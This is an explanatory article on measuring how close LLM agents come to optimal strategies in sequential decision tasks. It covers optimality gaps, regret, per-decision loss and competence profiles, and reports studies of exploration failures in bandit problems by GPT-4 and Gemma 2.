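# Do Large Language Models Find Locally Good or Globally Optimal Strategies in Sequential Decision Tasks?

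## What is the difference between a locally good and a globally optimal strategy?

Sequential decision making means choosing a series of actions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is chosen. Examples include ordering a shop's stock every week, playing chess and planning delivery routes. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this kind of work too. A model can do such a task passably without finding the best strategy that the task allows. Most of the terms for describing this difference come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn from rewards.

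### Agents, states and returns

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary computer code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness builds a prompt, sends it to the model, carries out any action specified in the reply and includes the result in the next prompt. It repeats this without human intervention.

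Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, run this loop on the game Snake, in which a snake on a ten-by-ten grid eats apples and must not hit the edge, another snake or itself. At each step, the code describes the board in text, both as a list of coordinates and as a grid of characters. The model replies, and a parser searches the reply for one of four moves. If it finds none, the agent takes no action that turn. The board then changes, and the agent receives a reward of plus 1 for eating an apple or minus 3 for a collision, which also ends the game.

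The *state* is the situation at a given step, here the positions of the snakes and the apples. An *action* is a move the agent can make, and the *reward* is the score it gets for a single step. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state it can meet. The everyday word for a policy is "strategy". The *return* is the total reward over the whole task. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a paper on training agents, writes it as the sum R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the reward for the first step and T is the number of steps.

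Strictly, the policy belongs to the agent, not just the model. Dilkes and colleagues count the prompt template, the text-generation settings and the parser as parts of it. The same model can therefore have a better or worse policy in a different harness, so when someone reports that "the model" played badly, the harness may be part of the cause.

Researchers usually model such a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Often the agent sees only part of the state (a phone-support agent cannot see which settings on the customer's phone are wrong), and the model is then called a partially observable Markov decision process.

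The best possible policy in a Markov decision process satisfies a condition that fits on one line, the *Bellman equation*, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives it in essentially this form:

V(s) = max over a of ( R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) )

Here s is the current state, and V(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from s onward. The variable a ranges over the available actions, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward still counts when it comes one step later. In a task with a known number of steps, γ can be 1, so that rewards count equally whenever they come.

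In words, a state is worth the best available sum of two things: what an action pays now, and what the situation it leaves behind is worth. A *greedy choice* takes the option that looks best at this step and leaves out the second part. (Reinforcement-learning texts also call an action greedy when it maximizes the whole sum. That kind of greed is harmless, provided the values of the later states are right.)

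### A manager with four periods

Suppose a manager runs a firm for four periods and in each one either harvests or invests. Harvesting earns 10. Investing earns 0, but once the manager has invested twice, every later period earns an extra 30. Earnings count equally in all four periods.

| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest every time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
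| Invest once, then harvest | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Harvest, invest, invest, harvest | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Invest every time | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Invest twice, then harvest twice | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Harvesting every time is the greedy policy, because it takes an immediate 10 over 0 in each period. Replacing any one of the four harvests with an investment lowers the return from 40 to 30, since a single investment does not increase later harvests. Always harvesting is therefore a *local optimum*, a strategy that no single small change improves, although a very different one would do better. Investing in both periods 1 and 2 doubles the return to 80, the highest of all sixteen possible plans, so that plan is the *global optimum*. Whether a strategy is a local optimum depends on what counts as a small change. A manager who routinely tried pairs of changes would not get stuck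 on always harvesting.

The Bellman equation finds the better plan by working backwards from the last period. With three periods left, the manager can still collect at most 80 after one investment, but only 40 after none. In period 1, investing is therefore worth 0 + 80 = 80 and harvesting is worth 10 + 40 = 50. Harvesting first has a per-decision loss of 30, even though the manager collects 10 that period. A second harvest adds a loss of 10, bringing the optimality gap to 40. With two periods left and no investments made, harvesting is the best choice, so someone who inspected only the second half of the run would find no mistakes.

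Always harvesting fails a stricter check than swapping single choices. As Murphy explains, a policy is optimal if its action in every state is the best one, given what that same policy would earn afterwards. This includes states that the policy never reaches. Suppose the manager had already made one investment and had three periods left. Harvesting in all three earns 30, while investing again and then harvesting twice earns 80, so the policy is wrong in that state. Correcting it there has no immediate effect, because a manager who always harvests never reaches that state, but it raises the value of a first investment from 30 to 80. A second correction then takes the policy from the local optimum to the global one.

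A greedy strategy can be globally optimal. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) describe a phone-support agent that has to make three checks using as few of the customer's turns as possible. In eight past cases, roaming was off in six, the phone was in airplane mode in four, and the network setting was wrong in four. The network check takes two turns and the others take one each. Always choosing the check with the highest chance of finding a fault per turn uses 21 turns over the eight cases, while the other five possible orders use between 22 and 30. This rule finds the global optimum without looking ahead, but the task has no step like the manager's first investment, which pays off only if a second one follows. A good score on such a task is therefore not evidence that an agent can plan.

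### Four ways of falling short

A return of 40 where 80 was possible can result from at least four different faults. They are easy to confuse, and the return alone doesn't show which occurred.

An agent may prefer earlier rewards to later ones, as when the manager knows about the bonus but takes the 10 anyway. The discount factor, γ, represents this preference in the Bellman equation. At γ = 0, the agent is "myopic", in Murphy's word, and cares only about the immediate reward. For the four-period firm, harvesting throughout gives the highest discounted total when γ is below about 0.58, the point where 3γ² = 1. Such a manager values each period's earnings at less than 58% of the previous period's. Whether impatience is a mistake therefore depends on the goal. If the owners want the highest total over four periods, a manager who acts as if γ were 0.5 is maximizing the wrong sum, though possibly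 without making any errors in doing so.

An agent may also handle one part of the decision well and neglect another. Suppose the manager also sets a price, and invests perfectly but picks a price that halves the firm's takings. The last two periods then bring in 20 each, for a return of 40. A manager who sets the right price but never invests also earns 40, so the return alone doesn't show whether a manager needs advice on pricing or on investment.

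People do this too. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) recalled a 1930s field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which two public agencies ran jointly. The heads of the agencies agreed on the programme's aims but constantly quarrelled over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have compared what an extra dollar achieved in each use. They had no way to calculate that, so the public works official judged spending by the state of the grounds and the recreation official judged it by the supervised play. Simon called this subgoal identification.

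An agent may also settle on a strategy before it has tried enough alternatives. Suppose the manager doesn't know about the bonus. A single experimental investment earns nothing and changes nothing afterwards, so the evidence still favours harvesting. This is the tension between *exploration*, trying options to learn what they are worth, and *exploitation*, using the option that now seems best. Occasional random experiments rarely reveal the bonus. If the manager harvests by default but picks an action at random in one period out of ten, half of those random picks are harvests anyway. It therefore invests in only one period out of twenty, and the bonus shows up in only about one four-period run in 140. Even a perfectly patient manager could fail this way, because it doesn't know there is a bonus to wait for. In 2026, Vatsa and Eiers saw a related failure in Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available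 model, on a simulated phone-support test. In most of its failures, the model handed the customer over to a human while there were still checks to try.

Finally, the agent may stop at a *feasible solution*, meaning any decision that follows the task's rules, whether or not it is the best one. Suppose the owners require the firm to earn at least 30 over the four periods. Thirteen of the sixteen plans meet this requirement. One of them, to harvest twice, invest once and harvest again, earns exactly 30. The manager could improve it by changing a single choice, so a feasible solution need not even be a local optimum. An agent that submits its plan after checking only that it meets the requirements has not tried to optimize it.

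Any of these faults can occur without the others. The impatient manager may know every payoff, and the one who gets the price wrong may have explored every investment plan and chosen the best. The faults also need different remedies. Telling the manager about the bonus corrects ignorance but not impatience. An experiment can therefore test for ignorance by giving a model the full rules. If the model still harvests, lack of information about the payoffs is no longer a good explanation.

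### When the best strategy costs too much to find

The manager can check sixteen plans by hand in a minute, but over forty periods there would be more than a trillion. The Bellman equation reduces the work to calculating 120 values, one for each combination of periods left and investments made so far (none, one, or at least two). This reduction depends on the state being simple. A shop with ten products, each at any of a hundred stock levels, already has 10²⁰ states. Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality, and Murphy notes that it typically forces them to approximate. Exact solutions are even harder to find when part of the state is hidden from the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats Simon's observation that solving chess exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

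Simon's answer was *satisficing*, which means going through the options until one meets a threshold fixed in advance, called the aspiration level, and then stopping. In the lecture, he said a decision maker can do this by finding either the exact optimum of a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. His own work on factory planning took the first approach. It assumed that all costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best production rule easy to compute. That rule was optimal for the assumed factory but at best satisfactory for a real one. On this view, an agent that misses the global optimum of a large problem has not necessarily decided badly, because improving on a good approximation may not be worth the effort. How good the approximation must be depends on the aspiration level. A manager who would be content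 with 40 can stop at harvesting, while one who insists on more than 70 must find the only plan that achieves it.

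## How can an agent's choices be measured against the best possible strategy?

The *optimality gap* is the best possible return minus the return the agent got. The manager of the four-period firm who always harvests has a gap of 40.

A gap of 40 means little to someone who doesn't know the firm, and averaging gaps over tasks with different units makes no sense. Researchers therefore often convert returns into a *normalized score*:

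score = (agent's return − floor) / (best return − floor)

An agent's choices can be scored on a scale where the best possible strategy gets 1 and the strategy chosen as the baseline gets 0. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how programs learn by imitating an expert, assigns 1 to the expert and 0 to a bad policy.

The evaluator's choice of floor can change the conclusion. With a floor of zero earnings, always harvesting scores 40/80, or 0.5. The worst of the sixteen plans earns 20, and with that as the floor the score drops to 20/60, or 0.33. A manager who flips a coin every period averages 42.5, so with random play as the floor, always harvesting scores about −0.07, slightly worse than coin flips. Random play is usually the most useful floor because a positive score then means the agent's choices beat guessing. Some benchmarks replace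 negative scores with 0, which hides how far below the floor a decision fell. *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026), a set of optimization problems for AI agents, does this.

### Regret, and what it compares with

*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses over time compared with always acting optimally. Suppose the four-period firm is restarted many times. A manager who always harvests earns 40 less than the best plan in each run, so the regret after a hundred runs is 4,000. A manager who switches to the best plan after five runs has a regret of 200, however many runs follow. Researchers call an agent "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if its total regret does not. The second manager is no-regret in this sense because the 200 is spread over more and more runs.

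Many papers use a narrower definition. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, a study of GPT-4 and other models of its time, define it as

Regret = Σ f_t(π_t) − min over π of Σ f_t(π)

Here f_t gives the loss from each possible choice in round t, and π_t is the agent's choice in that round. The second sum is the total loss from the best single choice, picked in hindsight and fixed for all rounds, using the losses the agent faced. This comparison is fair when today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's payoffs, but it fails in the four-period firm. A manager who always harvests faces payoffs of 10 for harvesting and 0 for investing in every period. Given those payoffs, the best fixed choice is to harvest, so the regret is zero, even though the manager earns only half the possible return. Regret can therefore be low while the optimality gap is large whenever early choices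 change what later ones can earn.

### The loss from a single decision

To find out which choices caused a gap, an evaluator needs a value for every action in every state. The usual symbol is Q\*(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus the best return attainable afterwards. The highest Q\* among the available actions is V\*(s), the state value from the Bellman equation. The *per-decision loss* is then

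loss = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

The loss is zero for a best action and positive for any other. For the manager who always harvests, the figures are as follows.

| Period | Value of investing | Value of harvesting | Loss from harvesting | Highest final return still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The losses add up to 40, the optimality gap, because each decision lowers the highest possible final return by the amount of its loss. The last column shows this highest possible return falling from 80 before the first decision to 40, the actual return, after the last.

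With dice or uncertain demand, events outside the agent's control also move the figure up and down. V\* already averages over those events, so their effects cancel out on average, which leaves an identity between expected values:

J\* − J = Σ over t of E[ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

J\* is the best expected return, J is the agent's expected return, and the states s_t and actions a_t come from the agent's own runs. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general form, now called the performance difference lemma, for any two policies with discounted rewards. Viano and colleagues state the lemma for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

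The values have to assume optimal play after each choice. Suppose an evaluator instead follows the best plan but values each step by what the always-harvesting manager would earn afterwards. The first investment then appears to lose 10, because that manager would never make the second. The second investment gains 50 and the two harvests change nothing, so the total gap is still 40, but the correct first step has been scored as a mistake. Always harvesting is a local optimum for the same reason, since investing once without investing again lowers earnings.

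### Why the share of correct moves can mislead

The manager who always harvests makes the best available choice in two of the four periods and loses half the return, but the two fractions match only by coincidence. A manager who harvests in period 1 and then plays perfectly gets three of the four choices right and loses 30, while one who plays perfectly until the last period and then invests also gets three right but loses only 10.

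*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which several models played 5,000 hands of blackjack, a game simple enough to compute the exact value of every move. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options and generates no text, chose the optimal move in 90.0% of its decisions. A crude rule that takes another card only when the total is below 12 did so in 68.6%. Yet both won 42.6% of their hands, against 44.0% for optimal play. The win rate showed no difference between them, while the share of optimal moves made the difference look very large. The loss in expected return per decision was more useful. Jev lost 0.010 and the crude rule 0.047, so Jev played clearly better, but even quite bad play in blackjack loses little compared with optimal play.

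An agent can also succeed when few of its moves match the best strategy. In the phone-support task that Vatsa and Eiers studied, the agent had to make every check, but the order hardly mattered, so it could depart from the computed order on most turns and still fix nearly every phone.

### Scoring the state the agent is actually in

Each of an agent's actions should be compared with the best action available at that point, because an early mistake can change which later actions are best. The firm's optimal plan is invest, invest, harvest, harvest. Suppose a manager harvests first, then invests twice and harvests at the end, for a return of 50. These choices differ from the plan in periods 1 and 3, but only the first harvest was a mistake, and it lowered the return by 30. By period 3 the manager had made only one investment, and a second was worth 40, against 20 for harvesting. Following the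 original plan at that point would have lost another 20.

The reference action must therefore be the best one in the state the agent has reached, including any state it reached by mistake. Deußer and colleagues use this approach in five text-based games. It follows DAgger, an older training method in which an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. In one game, an agent on a grid follows instructions such as "go to the grey ball". Jev chose the reference action on 52% of first steps, but on only 7% of steps from the seventh onwards, when it was often walking repeatedly into the same wall or object. Scoring against a fixed list of moves would not have separated the initial error from the failure to recover from it.

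This method still covers only the states that the agent visits, so it can miss a terrible plan for a situation that never comes up during the test. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, address this for small card and board games. They start some hands with scripted moves that put the model in positions good players almost never reach, then score its play from there.

### Building a competence profile

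Because per-decision losses add up, an evaluator can group them by type of decision to produce a *competence profile*, which gives an agent's score on each decision component. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) does this for 60 small puzzles about time travel. The agent may read records of past events and then travel back to change something, but whatever it has read must stay true. In one puzzle, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head is on a van, and there is a 30% chance that someone has already loaded it. An agent that hasn't read a certain photo can go back and load the head itself, which guarantees success if it has also looked up where to send the dancers. If the agent reads the photo and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer change that. Reading the photo first therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%, a loss of 0.7.

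In the puzzles with such a trap, at least 97% of the total loss for Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came from the choice of what to read, and almost none from what the models did after travelling back. When reading had no side effects, the same three models lost almost nothing. The success rate alone could not have identified this narrow weakness.

Sorting losses works when each step involves one kind of decision. If a manager sets a price and a research budget in the same step, the loss belongs to the pair. A *substitution test* can help here. The evaluator replaces the agent's choices in one component with optimal ones, leaves the agent in charge of the rest and runs the task again. A rerun is necessary because a better price changes the firm's cash and customers, and the agent may respond to that when it sets the research budget. Suppose the returns come out like this:

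| | Agent's own research | Optimal research |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's own price** | 40 | 60 |
| **Optimal price** | 50 | 100 |

The total gap is 60. If the evaluator corrects the price first, the return rises by 10, and correcting research then adds 50. If the evaluator corrects research first, the return rises by 20, and correcting the price then adds 40. So pricing accounts for 10 or 40 of the gap, and research for 50 or 20, depending on the order of correction.

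Averaging over the two orders gives 25 for pricing and 35 for research. This average is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, give the general formula and apply it to AI agents:

φ_i = Σ over S of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of components, S is any set of components that doesn't include component i, and v(S) is the result when the evaluator substitutes only the components in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the components before i are exactly those in S. With two components, each of the two orders counts for half.

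Yang and colleagues split an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. They started with a small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, in all four modules, then replaced it with the model under test in some or all of them, covering all 16 combinations of the two models. Each extra module doubles the number of combinations, so ten modules would need 1,024 sets of runs.

The Shapley value has attractive properties, such as shares that always add up to the whole gap, but the division is partly a convention. In the example, correcting the price alone gains 10 and correcting research alone gains 20. The remaining 30 appears only when both are right. Nothing about the firm determines how to divide that 30 between the two corrections, and the Shapley value splits it evenly. For an owner who can fix only one component, the relevant numbers are the 10 and the 20. If everything else will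 be fixed anyway, they are the 40 lost by leaving the price wrong and the 50 lost by leaving research wrong. It is safest to publish all four returns.

How much interactions between an agent's components matter depends on the task. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five add-ons for language model agents. With Llama-3.1-8B on a question-answering test, adding a self-review step to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193. When the agent also had instructions for structured reasoning, the same step left the score about level, at 0.220 against 0.215. A single number for the value of self-review would hide this difference between the two agents. But a model that gave each add-on a fixed effect explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores, so interactions accounted for a fairly small part of the variation in this case.

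"Optimal price" is also ambiguous in a substitution test. It can mean the price from the best overall plan or the best price given the research the agent actually does. Evaluators need to say which they used, because substituting the price from the best overall plan can lower the return. A firm with a poor product, for example, may do very badly at a price that suits an excellent one.

Substitution can also show which stage of a single decision causes the loss. In a simulated coding task, Vatsa and Eiers asked a language model to estimate the relevant probabilities, then gave those estimates to a standard optimization program. The program's decisions were as good with these estimates as with the true probabilities, but the model's own choices were worse. The estimates were good enough for that task, so the loss arose when the model turned them into a choice.

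### What the reference strategy allows one to claim

All these measures depend on a *reference strategy*, which is the standard for comparison. A proven optimum supports the strongest claim, an exact figure for how much the agent lost. Xu and colleagues kept a problem in their benchmark only if two independently written exact solvers found the same unique best answer. Such proofs are mostly available for small or specially structured tasks, and they may apply only to the task as it was modeled. Vatsa and Eiers point out that their solution is optimal for the states they chose to represent, so a better policy may exist if those states omit something relevant.

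The reference also needs the same information as the agent. Two of the reference players that Deußer and colleagues use have access to hidden facts, such as the location of objects that the agent hasn't seen yet. An agent without those facts has to search, which takes longer even if it searches perfectly, so part of any gap between the agent and such a reference comes from the missing information. An optimum computed with the hidden facts is still useful as an upper limit on how well a player without them can do on average.

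In games against an opponent, the best strategy depends on what the opponent does, so researchers often compare an agent's choices with an *equilibrium* instead. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, but it doesn't win as much as possible from a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each move at random a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, that breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins every round. The paper player would still score worse on a measure of distance from equilibrium. Kingston and colleagues, who use a computed equilibrium as their reference, note this problem and also that a game can have several equilibria and that an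 action can add to the distance even when it is worth just as much as the reference action. They therefore treat the distance as a deviation from the reference, not as a loss of value.

For large tasks, the best available standard is often the best known strategy, perhaps one that an expert designed by hand. If the agent earns 90 and the best known strategy earns 100, the true gap is at least 10 but could be much larger. The agent could also beat the reference. In the household tasks that Deußer and colleagues use, for example, the hand-coded expert finishes only 90.3% of the games. Jev agreed with that expert on only 17.9% of its steps, but part of the disagreement came from the fixed order in which the expert searches rooms, and searching in a different order isn't necessarily an error.

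Comparing an agent with human players shows whether it could do a person's job as well as that person. The result depends heavily on which people took part, how much practice they had and what they stood to gain. People fall short of the optimum too, so an agent can outperform every person in a study and still earn less than half of the possible return. An agent that loses to experts may still be close to the optimum.

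### Ties, luck and unstated goals

When several actions are equally good, a reference program usually picks one of them, and an agent that picks another appears to be wrong. Agreement with the reference is therefore only a lower bound on the quality of the agent's choices, as Deußer and colleagues note. Per-decision loss avoids this problem because every action with the highest value has a loss of zero. It can also explain odd behaviour. In Zhang's puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes read a record that blocked the change it needed, and in 39% of those cases it attempted the change anyway. No plan could succeed by then, so the attempt had a loss of zero, and the mistake was the earlier decision to read the record.

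Counting every tied action as correct creates a different problem, because random play may then score well. Kingston and colleagues test whether a model's action is a best response to what the model says it believes about the opponent's hidden cards or pieces. A random action passes this test 50% of the time in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, and 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. A model that passes half the time is therefore doing no better than chance in Kuhn poker, but well above chance in Liar's Dice.

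Luck affects returns much more than it affects per-decision losses. In the dragon puzzle, an agent that makes the mistake of reading the photo will still succeed three times in ten, because the head is already on the van. A count of successes would miss the mistake in those cases, but the per-decision loss is 0.7 whatever the photo shows. Even a large sample may not average out the luck. After 5,000 hands of blackjack, the margins of error for Jev's win rate and the optimal policy's still overlapped. When an evaluator can't compute values for each decision, it helps to test the reference strategy on the same random draws as the agent. Zhang ran the optimal policy on the same hidden worlds that the models faced. It succeeded in 91% of the trap episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 67%, so an unusually hard set of worlds can't explain the difference.

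An agent may also fall short of the best strategy because nobody told it the goal. Vatsa and Eiers let whoever runs the agent choose what to minimize, such as the number of turns a customer has to take. If the prompt asks an agent only to fix the phone, but the evaluator scores it on turns, extra turns are evidence about the prompt as much as about the agent. A manager who doesn't know when the firm will close has a similar problem, because the value of an investment depends on how many periods remain. Rerunning the task with the missing information shows how much it mattered. The original prompt for the grid game didn't explain that walking into an object leaves the agent where it is. When Deußer and colleagues added an explanation, Jev's success rate rose only from 20.8% to 25.6%, so the omission accounted for a small part of the failures.

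Finally, some studies have no outside reference and divide each score by the best result in the sample. Suppose three models earn 30, 40 and 50 in the four-period firm, where the optimum is 80. Their scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the third looks perfect although it fell 30 short. If a fourth model then earns 80, the first three scores drop to about 0.38, 0.5 and 0.63, even though those models' decisions haven't changed. Such scores can rank models within one study, but they don't measure the distance to the optimum, and comparing them across studies is meaningless without the raw returns.

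## Do models try enough options before they settle on one?

In the four-period firm, even a patient manager could miss the best plan because it never learned that a bonus existed. The *multi-armed bandit* isolates this problem. A player has several buttons, each with its own unknown average payout, and presses one per round for a fixed number of rounds. The player sees only the payout from the button it pressed. The buttons never change, so a press affects later rounds only through what the player learns from it.

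### How a greedy player gets stuck

Suppose button A gives 1 point 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, while button B gives 1 point 40% of the time. A greedy player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average so far. If A gives nothing on its first press and B gives 1 point, the player presses B forever, because A's average stays at 0 and B's can never fall to 0. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the player then earns 0.2 points less per round on average than by pressing A. Playing longer doesn't help, because the player never tries A again.

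The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, avoids this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, the player tries every button once and then always presses the one with the highest index:

index(a) = average(a) + √( 2 ln t / n(a) )

Here t is the number of presses so far, n(a) is how many of them went to button a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bonus shrinks each time the player presses the button and grows slowly while the player ignores it. After the same unlucky start, the next rounds could go like this:

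| Round | A: presses, average | A's index | B: presses, average | B's index | Press | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0.00 | 1.18 | 1, 1.00 | 2.18 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0.00 | 1.48 | 2, 0.50 | 1.55 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0.00 | 1.67 | 3, 0.33 | 1.29 | A | 1 |
| 6 | 2, 0.50 | 1.77 | 3, 0.33 | 1.37 | A | … |

In round 5, B still has the higher average, so the greedy player would press it again. UCB returns to A because one press of A is weak evidence against it. Even if B had given a reward every time, UCB would have gone back to A in round 7. UCB never stops pressing any button, but it presses the bad ones less and less often, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

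### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main test, which lasted 100 rounds, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the game and contained the results so far. The researchers varied the story (buttons or online advertisements), whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, and whether it listed every past round or summarized them as a count and an average for each button. They also varied whether the model reasoned before answering and whether it named one button or gave a probability for each.

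With only 10 or 20 runs, total reward was too noisy to separate good players from bad ones, so the researchers counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the player never presses the best button after a certain point (here, in the last 50 rounds). A player that has stopped pressing the best button also no longer gets evidence that could correct its choice.

| Player | Suffix failures | Median reward |
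|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt plus reasoning | 50% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt plus summary | 60% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt plus hint | 70% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reinforced reasoning | 0% | 0.47 |

Rewards are scaled so that always pressing a worse button averages 0 and always pressing the best one averages 1. Each GPT-4 row covers only ten runs, so the difference between 50% and 70% means little. When GPT-4 answered with probabilities, it avoided suffix failures by spreading its presses too evenly, and never concentrated on the best button.

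Only the set-up in the last row succeeded. It combined the hint, the summary and an instruction to reason. The prompt repeated that instruction at the end because GPT-4 often didn't follow it otherwise. Without the repetition, three runs in ten failed. In a longer test with 200 rounds and 40 runs, the full set-up had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead of the summary. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

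GPT-4 could therefore explore, but only when the harness averaged the past results for each option. Krishnamurthy and colleagues doubt that this would work on harder problems. With hundreds of options, each tried once or twice, a table of averages is hardly shorter than the raw history.

### Knowing the right button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). They ran each model on 64 bandits with ten buttons for 50 rounds and measured *action coverage*, the share of buttons the model had pressed at least once. With written reasoning, the 2B model covered about 40% and the two larger ones about 65%. Without it, all three covered only about 25%. Coverage stopped growing after around ten of the 50 rounds. With 20 buttons, even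 the largest models tried only 45%.

A player that tries 6.5 of ten buttons on average will never try the best one in about a third of its runs, or somewhat fewer if it tends to stop searching after finding a good one. The models played greedily, strongly favouring the best of the few buttons they had tried.

The smallest model also had a cruder fault, *frequency bias*. It tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the prompt, even if that action's reward was low. To measure this, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2B model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and mostly made the greedy choice instead.

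To test whether the models failed to explore because they couldn't work out how, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of every button and act on the results. The model identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only about a quarter of the time and made the greedy choice 64% of the time. This is the *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model states or computes the right choice but then acts otherwise.

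The "greedy" choice here is the button with the highest UCB value among those the model had already tried. Since UCB ranks untried buttons ahead of all others, the greedy and correct choices differ only while some buttons remain untried. The gap in this test therefore arose mostly because the model worked out that a new button came next but didn't press it. Explaining the rule again in the prompt is unlikely to fix that.

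### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and chose a button, and the training made reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, regret fell for both models on bandits they had not seen in training. The 2B model's coverage of ten buttons first dropped, then rose to about half, 12 percentage points higher than before training. Frequency bias also weakened. After ten or fewer repetitions, the model picked the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still tended to pick that action after more repetitions. The trained models still explored less well than UCB.

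Rewarding exploration directly had a larger effect. When the researchers added 1 point during training for each untried button the model pressed, coverage rose from 50% to 70%. Training a model to imitate 32,000 runs of UCB brought its regret close to UCB's own. Letting the trained 2B model reason for up to 512 tokens (word fragments) instead of 256 raised it to the level of the trained 9B model. The method also raised the 2B model's average score against a random opponent in noughts and crosses from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win scores 1.

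The 27B model also did better without any training when the harness tried every button once before handing over to it. According to the 2025 preprint by Schmied and colleagues, this nearly closed the gap between the model and UCB. The model could choose well once it had a result for each button, so its main weakness was collecting those results.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always increase exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore text-based environments without a task and measured the share of important places, objects and states they found. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced its share from 28.5% to 18.8%. The difference is likely due to what each kind of training rewards. A model can't earn much reward from a bandit without testing several buttons, whereas a model with a set task may earn the most by heading straight for the goal.

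### When greedy play is good enough

Exploring can lower the total reward, so a greedy player isn't always wrong. Suppose one button always gives 10 points, and an untried one has a 10% chance of always giving 20 and a 90% chance of always giving nothing. Pressing the untried button once reveals which. Compared with pressing the known button, this has a 90% chance of losing 10 points, an expected loss of 9, and a 10% chance of gaining 10 points in every remaining round, including this one. Exploring therefore raises the expected total only if more than nine rounds remain. With fewer than nine, the greedy choice is optimal.

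A greedy player is also more likely to get stuck when rewards are noisier. In the example with buttons A and B, it has a 16% chance of getting stuck at once. If the buttons paid 75% and 25% of the time, the chance would be about 6%, and if A always paid and B never did, it would be zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran an easier test with four buttons, one paying 75% of the time and the rest 25%. Most GPT-4 set-ups played almost entirely greedily in this test, avoided suffix failures and earned high rewards.

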